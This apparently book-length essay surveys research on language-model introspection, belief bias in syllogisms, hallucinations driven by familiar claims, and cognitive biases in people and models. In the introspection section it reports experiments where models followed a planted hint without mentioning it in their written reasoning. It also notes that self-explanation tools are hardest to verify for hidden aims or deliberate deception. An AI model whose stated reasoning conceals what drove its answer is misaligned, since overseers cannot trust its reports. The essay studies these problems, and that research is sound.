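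Tracing a model's computation has its own weaknesses. Šekrst and Geld point out that the Anthropic researchers worked from a replacement model, which imitates the original in a form that people can read, so a trace is only as accurate as the imitation. The researchers can test a trace by intervening in the original model. In one test, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas active as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the trace had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed in this way.

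Some explanations are obviously false. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model reported picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training data.

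The reasoning a model writes out before it answers can also be misleading. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers planted a biasing hint in the prompt, and the models followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning, much as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. In other experiments, researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same.

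A model trained on people's accounts of their own thinking will tend to produce similar accounts whether or not it can detect anything about its own processing. The similarity is therefore limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Better evidence has to come from tests in which imitating people does not help.

### What a model can detect about itself

Comșa and Shanahan propose a modest definition of introspection, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They set it low and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether it was high or low. The output described the model's recent replies as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly concluded from this that the temperature was low. In the example they print with the temperature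 set high, the output gave no accurate answer.

The low-temperature answer meets the definition, but anyone reading the same replies could have reached the same conclusion, so Nisbett and Wilson would not have counted it as special access. Their comparison between participants and observers is a stricter test, and Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) applied a version of it to 21 openly available models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

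One study used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, so that only one of the two was grammatical. For each pair, it measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's. Similar models tend to agree anyway, which makes a fair comparison difficult, but some models in the study were well suited to it because they differed only in the random numbers that training had started from. These models' answers predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted each other's. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

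Another approach is to plant a concept in a model and test whether the model can detect it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. While the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, they added a pattern of activity that represented a concept, such as bread or death. They then removed the pattern, asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of the answer "yes". The wording of the exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could not have found the answer by rereading it.

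With no further explanation, the probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document on how a model might detect an injection, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Inside the model, the signal for "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end after an injection, but the last layers weakened it. A test based only on a model's answers could therefore miss information that the model has.

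The model could sometimes identify the concept too. From a list of nine, it picked "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". This is better evidence than the "yes" answers, because a general disturbance might make a model say "yes" more often but would not lead it to the right word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find some general disturbance, since the injections also made the model more likely to say "yes" to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this effect was larger than the effect on the question about injection.

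The ability also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent worked about as well as a technical one with the explanatory document. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about equally well when the prompt described the wrong kind of intervention. It apparently had some information about what was in its internal state but not about how it got there. This is roughly similar to the shoppers in the stockings study, who could report an impression but not its cause.

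These findings do not contradict those of Song and colleagues, because a planted concept is a much larger and stranger event than an ordinary preference between two sentences. Detection seems unreliable even for planted concepts. Wu cites earlier work at Anthropic, which used a similar method, as showing that the best models detected them only about 20% of the time.

### Pointing to a state and explaining it

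Anthropic has also built a tool that translates a model's internal states into English without relying on the model's own account. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns a state into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld argue in an October 2026 paper that this reward does not make the descriptions true. Suppose that, according to a description, the state responds to words like "sorry" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state, so the second could be false with little or no loss of reward. An accurate reconstruction shows that a description identifies a state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does.

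They compare this with human introspection, particularly choice blindness. The fluency and confidence of an explanation didn't show whether someone was explaining a real choice or a swapped one. The experimenters could tell the two apart only because they had recorded what each person picked. Šekrst and Geld likewise conclude that a model's explanation needs a check that doesn't depend on the explanation itself.

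That argument does not require people and models to invent reasons in the same way, and there is little evidence that they do. The verbaliser is a separate copy that reads a stored state afterwards, so it is more like an observer interpreting a brain scan than a person looking inward. People's explanations also seem to draw on several sources. In a 2021 experiment that Šekrst and Geld cite, people's reports about their choices reflected both their own brain activity and misleading feedback, and the feedback had more influence when the evidence from the brain was weak.

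Wu reports that models, similarly, were more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference was weak. This would mean that the error arises under similar conditions in people and models, but the measure of weakness is doubtful. Wu classed a preference as weak if it disagreed with the original human rater's choice, and a model can disagree with a person and still be sure.

The developers of the translation tool already treat its descriptions as hypotheses. In one check, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the model's internal state to match. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such checks but note that they are hardest to carry out when looking for hidden aims or deliberate deception, which is where developers most want to use the tool. An experimenter who has swapped two photographs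 knows which one the person chose, but nobody has a comparable record of a deceptive model's actual aim.

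## Accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable

When people judge whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, they tend to accept the argument if they believe the conclusion and reject it if they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias. Language models have shown it too, and it can lead them to hallucinate by stating that a document supports a claim when it doesn't.

### One set of premises, two conclusions

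A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used these premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The argument is valid, although its conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, is hard to believe. By the second premise, at least one cigarette is inexpensive. By the first, nothing inexpensive is addictive, so that cigarette is not addictive.

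Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises. In a world where expensive cigarettes are addictive, cheap ones are not, and nothing else is addictive, both premises are true but every addictive thing is a cigarette, and one such case is enough to show that the argument is invalid.

Evans and colleagues embedded arguments like these in short articles on topics such as smoking and police dogs. They asked students whether a conclusion followed if everything in the article was true. The table shows how often the students said yes.

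| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. A group in the second experiment saw only the premises, without the articles, and showed the same bias, so the articles did not cause it. In the third, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but the students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

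The students seemed to reason better about unbelievable conclusions. In the first experiment, validity raised acceptance of these by 38 percentage points and made no difference to acceptance of believable ones. One explanation is that people check the logic only when they disbelieve the conclusion. But a gap between percentages is a poor measure of reasoning ability, because it also depends on how readily a person accepts arguments in general. Suppose valid arguments feel, on average, one standard deviation more convincing than invalid ones. Someone with a strict threshold might accept 50% of the valid arguments and 16% of the invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. With a lenient threshold, the same person might accept 98% and 84%, a gap of 14 points, with no change in ability.

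In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, a believable conclusion made people more willing to call an argument valid but did not change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. The pattern varied with people's reasoning ability, so the average may hide differences between them.

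### The same weakness in language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written syllogisms to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5. People and all five models did better when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Their main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. Even among problems of the same type, those that were hard for people tended to be hard for models, and models were less confident about problems that took people longer.

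Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only a D without a 3 can break the rule, so the cards to turn over are the D and the 7. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Models also tended to do better with realistic rules, but they picked the two cards mentioned in the rule less often than people did, and more often picked a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F. People and models may therefore not have solved the task in the same way, even though the same change helped both.

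Belief bias has nearly disappeared in some newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared the accuracy of 14 models when logic and belief agreed and when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 percentage points in the best models and as much as 46.9 in the weakest. The average gap of 10.8 points is hard to interpret because the paper counts nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. By its own figures, nonsense words appear in about half of the arguments it classifies as conflicts between logic and belief. A model that merely tended to reject conclusions with unfamiliar words would therefore seem to have belief bias.

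Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably correct this bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the written steps often justified the believable answer. Evans and colleagues saw something similar when they recorded students' explanations. Students who rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion were less likely to mention the premises and more likely to bring up irrelevant information.

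Models trained to reason at length may do better. *DERELAB* (2026) tested a related error, confirmation bias, in which a model keeps a conclusion despite evidence against it. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. In one type of task, GPT-5-mini detected 95.4% of the time that new information weakened its conclusion, but its revised answer was right only 20.3% of the time.

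### When a familiar claim passes for a supported one

A model that answers questions from a document must judge whether the text supports a claim, as the students reading about cigarettes had to. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They asked each model whether a claim was true and, separately, whether another sentence supported it. They gave that other sentence a randomly chosen verb phrase so that the right answer to the second question would be "no". For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that George Bush is a politician from Texas.

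The models labeled many sentences as supporting a claim that they did not support. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to make this mistake when it labeled the claim itself as true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely.

Another experiment shows that even correct answers depended partly on memory. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other place and food. With the original names, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 92.3% of such implications. When McKenna and colleagues substituted other well-known names, producing sentences the model was unlikely to have seen, it identified 55.3%.

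This is the clearest link between a reasoning bias and hallucination because a single answer is an example of both. Like the students, the model treats a claim as supported because it is believable. The result is a false statement about the text, though the claim itself may be true. Unlike the invented birthdays, which came from a lack of knowledge, this error comes from knowledge the model has. In an example from McKenna and colleagues, a model asked about a company's rulebook might give a rule that appeared in its training data but isn't in the book.

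The error also weakens the usual remedy for fabrication, which is to give the model a reliable document. That helps only if the model takes its answer from the document.

McKenna and colleagues tested no people, so the link to human belief bias rests on the similarity of the tasks. They found that 9.6% of the random sentences happened to support the claim. The three models they tested date from 2022 and 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

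Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference. Replacing names with labels such as "location X" worked better. On the main set of sentences, the labels improved performance where memory pointed to the wrong answer but reduced it where memory pointed to the right one.

A 2026 contest, SemEval Task 11, rewarded systems for avoiding belief bias in syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the score as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + *c*)), where *c* measures how much believability affects the answers. A *c* of 1 cuts the score by about 41%. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each argument into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that checks only an argument's form. Believability can't affect the prover's result, though the translation may contain mistakes. People can also replace an argument's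 words with letters, but the Wason task shows that removing familiar content can make their reasoning worse.

### Framing, inaction and other biases

Researchers have looked for many other human biases in models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave models the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made intuitive errors on these puzzles, as it did on the Moses questions, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided such errors.

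Broader tests still find biases in language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Larger models were generally less biased, but most of the improvement came below 32 billion weights.

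The averages hide large differences between models. Framing, one of the eight biases, means choosing differently when the same facts are presented differently. Knipper and colleagues give the example of choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon has the better record, since 89% of their patients survive, but the second sounds better. On framing questions, o4-mini gave the biased answer 5.9% of the time and Gemma 2 9B gave it 84.2% of the time.

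Some of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased are reasonable. In one of their examples, an electrician and a therapist are standing together, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. They count guessing that the second person is the therapist as biased. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, then by Bayes' rule the clothes make that guess more likely to be right. In the case of Steve the librarian, by contrast, people ignored how many more farmers there were. The range of 17.8% to 57.3% therefore measures how often models gave answers counted as biased, not how often they were wrong.

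Models sometimes show a bias more strongly than people do. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger omission bias in models than in a representative sample of 285 Americans. A second study, with 474 participants, repeated the result. It also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a third study with everyday dilemmas found both biases in models and neither in people.

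Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of matched dilemmas, noting that the earlier work used only 13. In one dilemma, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend put down a badly injured deer. In the matching dilemma, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer keeps suffering in the first case and dies in the second. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both least often (6.3% of pairs) and Gemma 3 12B most often (55.0%). The larger model in each family did so less often than the smaller one.

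These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to produce the bias. The models averaged about 30% on these and 17% on a random sample from the full set. The test also can't separate reluctance to act from a tendency to answer "no", since doing nothing always requires that answer. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing. A model with a low rate may still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs, so it often chose to intervene whatever the result.

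In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) object to removing such biases wholesale. They argue that some human biases are useful in context, and that correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is. This objection is strong for moral dilemmas and guesses about people's jobs, but much weaker when a user asks what a rulebook contains.

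### Had the models read the experiments?

The classic syllogisms, like the word lists used to study false memories, may be in the models' training text. Trippas and colleagues reprint the cigarette syllogisms in a table that also gives the share of students who accepted each one. A model trained on such a page could reproduce the human error or the correct answer from memory instead of by reasoning.

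Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and tested both models and people on them. Knipper and colleagues had psychologists write 220 scenarios, then filled in different jobs, objects and numbers to produce 5,500 versions. By contrast, Poddar and colleagues adapted their syllogisms from the psychological literature, so the models that scored well could have relied partly on memory.

Testing a model on new problems rules out reciting a stored answer, but the model could still be copying people in a more general way. It may have learnt from thousands of ordinary arguments that people usually accept a believable conclusion, and it could apply that pattern to a new syllogism. To find out whether the bias comes from copying people, researchers would therefore need to look at the model's training as a whole.

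### Where the bias comes from

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found biases, including belief bias, in models trained to follow instructions, which suggested that this tuning was a source. To separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in each model.

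Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared tuning data. On a measure of group separation, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are fully distinct, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

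That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A score of 0.104 still indicates a lot of overlap, and OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data. Both pretrained models also showed almost no belief bias before tuning, scoring within 0.04 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After tuning on its original data, T5 scored 0.50 for valid arguments and 0.39 for invalid ones. OLMo scored 0.53 for invalid arguments but −0.32 for valid ones, and a negative score is the reverse of the human bias. Pretraining may determine which biases tuning brings out, but tuning seems to have mattered a great deal for belief bias.

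The error that McKenna and colleagues found is easier to trace to a stage of training. LLaMA and PaLM made it without any tuning, so pretraining alone can produce it.

Lampinen and colleagues explain that pretraining could produce this bias in two ways. Models might copy the bad arguments in human writing, or they might favour believable conclusions because most of what people write is believable, so favouring them helps to predict text. In the second case, a model could become biased even if its training data contained no bad arguments.

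*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a biased message from a user brings out the same bias in eight models, and found that it mostly didn't. Whichever bias a message contained, it tended to make the models more optimistic in their planning. This counts against the idea that models simply copy any bias they meet in a conversation, though it doesn't settle what they copy during training.

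### Telling the explanations apart

Limited working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, probably explains part of this bias in people. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* cites an experiment in which making up random numbers disrupted people's reasoning about syllogisms but tapping did not, as well as evidence that people with more working memory reason better. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted.

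Limited time is a less certain cause of belief bias. *When fast logic meets slow belief* argues that people have information about an argument's validity from an early stage, so the bias doesn't occur merely because beliefs come to mind before logic. It suggests that belief bias may instead be an average over different strategies, with some answers based on logic and others on belief.

A model has the premises in its prompt throughout, so it can't forget them as a person can. It may still do too little computation before answering, which would fit Qwen3-32B's improvement with extended reasoning. To compare the two limits, researchers could give people and models the same new syllogisms while varying people's time and memory load and the length of the models' reasoning. They would need to measure readiness to say "valid" separately from the ability to recognise valid arguments. If a heavier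 load reduced only that ability, the load would explain poor reasoning in general but not the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

To separate copying from adaptation, researchers need to control the training text, as Lampinen and colleagues propose. Researchers could train small models on text about an invented world in which most statements are true and every argument is valid. If the models still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they could not have copied the error. Training a second group on the same text with invalid arguments added would show how much copying contributes.

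A third experiment would test whether familiarity or belief misleads models about what a document supports. McKenna and colleagues assumed that a claim had appeared in a model's training data if the model classified it as true, so their main result can't separate familiarity from belief. Testing popular myths could, because a model may classify a myth as false even though it appeared thousands of times in the training data. If models wrongly classify such myths as supported by a document more often than they do obscure false claims, familiarity is enough to cause the error. Psychologists could run the same test on people by repeating false claims, labelled as false, before asking what a document supports.

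## Spotting one's own bias in a machine's decisions

When a model attributes a familiar rule to the wrong rulebook, a reader can catch the error by opening the rulebook. People who accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion seldom notice that there is anything to check. Practice at finding a machine's errors might therefore improve human judgement, which is part of the appeal of the 2023 claim that models hold up a mirror to people. The argument has four steps:

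1. Machines make the same kinds of error as people.
2. People notice these errors more easily in a machine than in themselves.
3. Noticing them teaches people a way of checking that works on new cases.
4. People then apply that check to their own judgements.

Noticing a machine's error, learning to check the machine, and learning to doubt oneself are separate steps, and each needs its own evidence. A student may notice that a chatbot invented a quotation and learn to look up every quotation it supplies, yet never doubt one that she remembers herself.

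Some human and model errors are more alike than others. People and some models accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, so both can be checked by asking whether the conclusion would still follow if it were hard to believe. Invented references have no such close human counterpart, because healthy people rarely make up an author, title and journal without knowing it. The check for invented references, searching a library catalogue, doesn't work for a person's childhood memories.

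Researchers can avoid this problem by training an algorithm on a person's own decisions, so that it learns whatever bias those decisions contain. They can also show people their own decisions and say that an algorithm made them. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) did both in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*.

### Rating hosts and drivers

The research comprised nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*. In the first, participants saw fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host's name, and rated how likely they would be to rent each one. The researchers gave the hosts distinctively white or distinctively African American names. They then told participants how a host's race can bias such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was,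 on a scale from 1 to 7, that this bias had influenced the set. There were four conditions:

| Ratings shown | Who the participant thought had made them |
|---|---|
| The participant's own | The participant |
| The participant's own | An algorithm |
| The participant's own | Another person |
| Those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings | An algorithm |

Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's.

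In other experiments, participants rated ride-hailing drivers on qualities such as driving skill and trustworthiness, using photographs that revealed the drivers' age, gender and attractiveness. The results were the same. Carey Morewedge reports in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the gap remained when participants could earn a cash bonus, and when they belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging gender bias.

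The bonus makes it less likely that people recognised the bias in their own ratings and hid it. But they earned it by agreeing with another participant who had seen the same ratings, so it rewarded agreement rather than accuracy. Someone who suspects every algorithm of racism would also report more bias in ratings labelled as an algorithm's. Participants thought that star ratings, a legitimate influence, had affected the algorithm's decisions about as much as their own, which counts against a general suspicion of algorithms, but they might still have suspected algorithms of racism in particular. Researchers could test this by checking whether participants whose own ratings show no racial bias also report more of it in ratings labelled as an algorithm's.

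The researchers also named the bias before asking about it. Someone debugging a model usually has to discover what is wrong.

### Why the label matters

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The finding is reliable, and *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reproduced it in three experiments with 969 participants. Celiktutan and colleagues found that their participants most prone to the blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in an algorithm than in themselves.

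Morewedge attributes this to people using different evidence in the two cases. Someone who has invited only men to speak on a panel remembers not thinking about gender and concludes that gender played no part. An audience member has no access to those thoughts and sees only that all the speakers are men. An algorithm's workings are just as hidden, so people judge it by its results. This fits the shoppers' denials in the stockings experiment, since they presumably couldn't remember thinking about position.

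Self-protection probably also contributes. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Morewedge says that most people want to ignore race when they rate someone, so they find it threatening to think that race influenced them. Preferring a host with five stars isn't threatening, which would explain why the gap appeared for race but not for star ratings.

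If this explanation is right, the effect should not depend on a machine making the decisions, and participants did see just as much bias when they thought another person had made the ratings. An algorithm still has a practical advantage, because developers can train it on a person's decisions, which nobody can do with a colleague. It can also summarise many decisions at once. A single choice of host proves little about racial bias, but a consistent difference across dozens of similar listings is hard to explain away.

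The advantage may be smallest for the people who need it most. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased hiring software, cites evidence that people are more likely to call out a bias that opposes their own views. It predicts that people with a negative view of Turkish applicants will be less likely to correct scores that put those applicants at a disadvantage. Such scores may look right to them because the scores match their prejudice.

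People who build models may not see them as outsiders do, either. One AI practitioner interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) said that developers trust their models because they built them, and that this trust "makes it harder to see what is wrong". If distance from a decision makes bias visible, the people who do the most debugging may have lost some of that distance.

### Correcting the ratings on the screen

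In their final experiment, Celiktutan and colleagues showed each participant their own ratings, attributed either to the participant or to an algorithm trained on the participant's decisions. After judging the ratings, participants could change them. They were more likely to correct ratings attributed to an algorithm, and those ratings ended up less biased than the ones attributed to the participants themselves.

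So participants corrected existing ratings after the bias had been pointed out to them. Neither Morewedge's account nor Boston University's describes a later round in which participants rated new listings without help. Suppose someone rates similar listings 5.1 on average when the host has a white-sounding name and 4.6 when the name sounds African American. They might reduce that gap from 0.5 to 0.1 when correcting those ratings, then rate the next batch of hosts with a gap of 0.5 again. As both accounts describe the experiment, that would count as a success.

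There is also a reason to expect the lesson not to carry over. Morewedge writes that people blame algorithms, and call the result "algorithmic bias" even when the algorithm learnt it from human decisions. People may find the bias easy to see because they don't regard it as theirs. Telling them that the ratings are their own would remove the distance that helped them, but they have no reason to change unless they are told.

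Amazon is a company-level example of this. In 2015 it tested a program for sorting job applications and found that the program favoured men. Morewedge attributes this bias to the past decisions of Amazon's managers. Amazon scrapped the program, but that alone could not make the managers fairer.

Correcting the output is still worthwhile where software stands between a person's judgement and its consequences, and it may not require the person to recognise their own bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* lists three common strategies: restructuring the judgement, changing people's ability or motivation, and changing how they process information. Hiding hosts' names from guests would be one way to restructure the judgement, and it would work on guests who never learn that they are biased.

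These experiments tested only social biases, involving race, gender, age or attractiveness. Detecting such a bias means comparing many decisions to see whether an irrelevant feature made a difference. Fabrication requires a different check, because a single invented quotation is wrong regardless of any pattern across other outputs. The experiments therefore offer little evidence that seeing a chatbot make things up would help people notice their own false memories.

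### Distrusting a chatbot and learning to check it

In 2023, Christopher Howell, a teacher at Elon University, had his students generate essays with ChatGPT and then grade them. All 63 essays contained errors, including invented quotations and sources.

The exercise could have changed the students in three ways, any one of which could occur without the others. They might have become more distrustful of chatbots in general. They might have become better at telling a chatbot's true statements from its false ones. Or they might have become better judges of their own beliefs, for instance by asking where they got a statistic before repeating it from memory.

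Howell's result is strong evidence about the ChatGPT of early 2023 but only weak evidence about the students, because a student who had merely learnt to reject everything would also have done well. The Moses tests that contained only flawed questions had the same problem. Newer models invent fewer sources, so someone who distrusts everything will now reject more real ones, and the remaining errors are harder to find.

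Assessing a lesson on hallucination only with tests before and after it has another weakness, because people often improve just by taking a similar test twice. Students may also guess what the teacher hopes to see. If they report more caution about chatbots after an hour on chatbot errors, they may only be showing that they understood the lesson's message.

Li and Fan did use a control group, though not in a classroom. They paid participants to find and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. The resulting predictions were less biased than those in the control condition and equally accurate. If participants had simply distrusted the algorithm, they would probably have overruled it when it was right, making the predictions less accurate. This is good evidence that people can check an algorithm better when they have a reason to, but Li and Fan measured the corrected predictions, not participants'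 opinions of themselves.

Skill at checking one thing often fails to transfer to another. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) cite weather forecasters, whose stated chances of rain closely match how often it rains, but who are overconfident about general knowledge. Forecasters get daily practice and clear feedback on predicting rain, far more than a student gets from grading an essay, and it still doesn't make them well calibrated on everything.

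AI practitioners look for errors in models for a living, and some of those interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* connect bias in models with bias in people. One said that nobody can talk about bias in AI "without talking about bias in ourselves". But the interviewees also said that awareness alone rarely solved the problem, and interviews can't show whether their own judgement had improved. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people can absorb a biased system's bias while underestimating its influence, so working with such a system may even do harm.

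### Training that shows people their own errors

Any benefit from studying machine errors should be compared with the benefit of training people to be less biased. Many researchers have been pessimistic about such training. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, note that a standard handbook on judgement and decision-making gave it one chapter out of 35. Morewedge and colleagues nevertheless found that a single training session had large effects.

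They compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined three biases, acted them out and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to bring out the same biases. After each level, they estimated how biased they had been and then received feedback on their actual bias. The game showed players their own biases, as the algorithm was meant to do for people rating Airbnb hosts, but in the game the errors were clearly the player's own.

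The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias, and the tendency to attribute behaviour to a person's character when the situation caused it. The second covered three other biases, using a new video and a new game. The table shows how far overall bias fell from its level before training.

| | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
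| Experiment 1 (follow-up after 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2 (follow-up after 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

For the bias blind spot alone, the game had a standardised effect of 0.98 on the same day and 0.89 eight weeks later, while the video had an effect of 0.49 both times. A method that uses an algorithm should be expected to exceed these figures, because they concern the bias that the algorithm is supposed to bypass and the researchers measured them in people's later judgements of themselves.

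The training game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but players also improved on the other three and still did better on them eight weeks later.

Two weaknesses make the figures less certain. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. About a fifth of the participants who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious.

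Ludwig and colleagues argue that earlier training failed for lack of practice, and that software can now supply it cheaply. They describe a randomised trial by Oeindrila Dube and colleagues with 2,070 Chicago police officers. The training included a simulator that put officers in ambiguous situations and gave them feedback on errors in their decisions. The training reduced both their use of non-lethal force and their discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23%, and narrowed racial disparities in those arrests. The simulator was one part of a larger programme, so it may not account for all of these effects.

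This is much better evidence of improved human judgement than the Airbnb experiments, because the officers were making real decisions on their own. But the software in the trial found people's errors, while the argument is about people finding errors in software.

### Learning from someone else's mistakes

One experiment comes close to testing whether watching errors from the outside helps. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) randomly assigned people to play the second of the two games, watch the video, or take a five-minute break. A fourth group watched another participant play. These observers saw and heard everything on the player's computer in real time, including the mistakes and the feedback, but could not communicate with the player.

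Everyone took tests before and after. The tests covered anchoring (an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it), judging probability by resemblance (as with Steve the librarian), and assuming that other people share one's views. People also took a separate test in which they tried to identify these biases in descriptions of someone else. The table gives the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

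| Group | People | Reduction in own bias | Improvement in recognising bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute break | 74 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Watched the video | 73 | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| Watched someone play | 64 | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Played the game | 66 | 2.00 | 1.35 |

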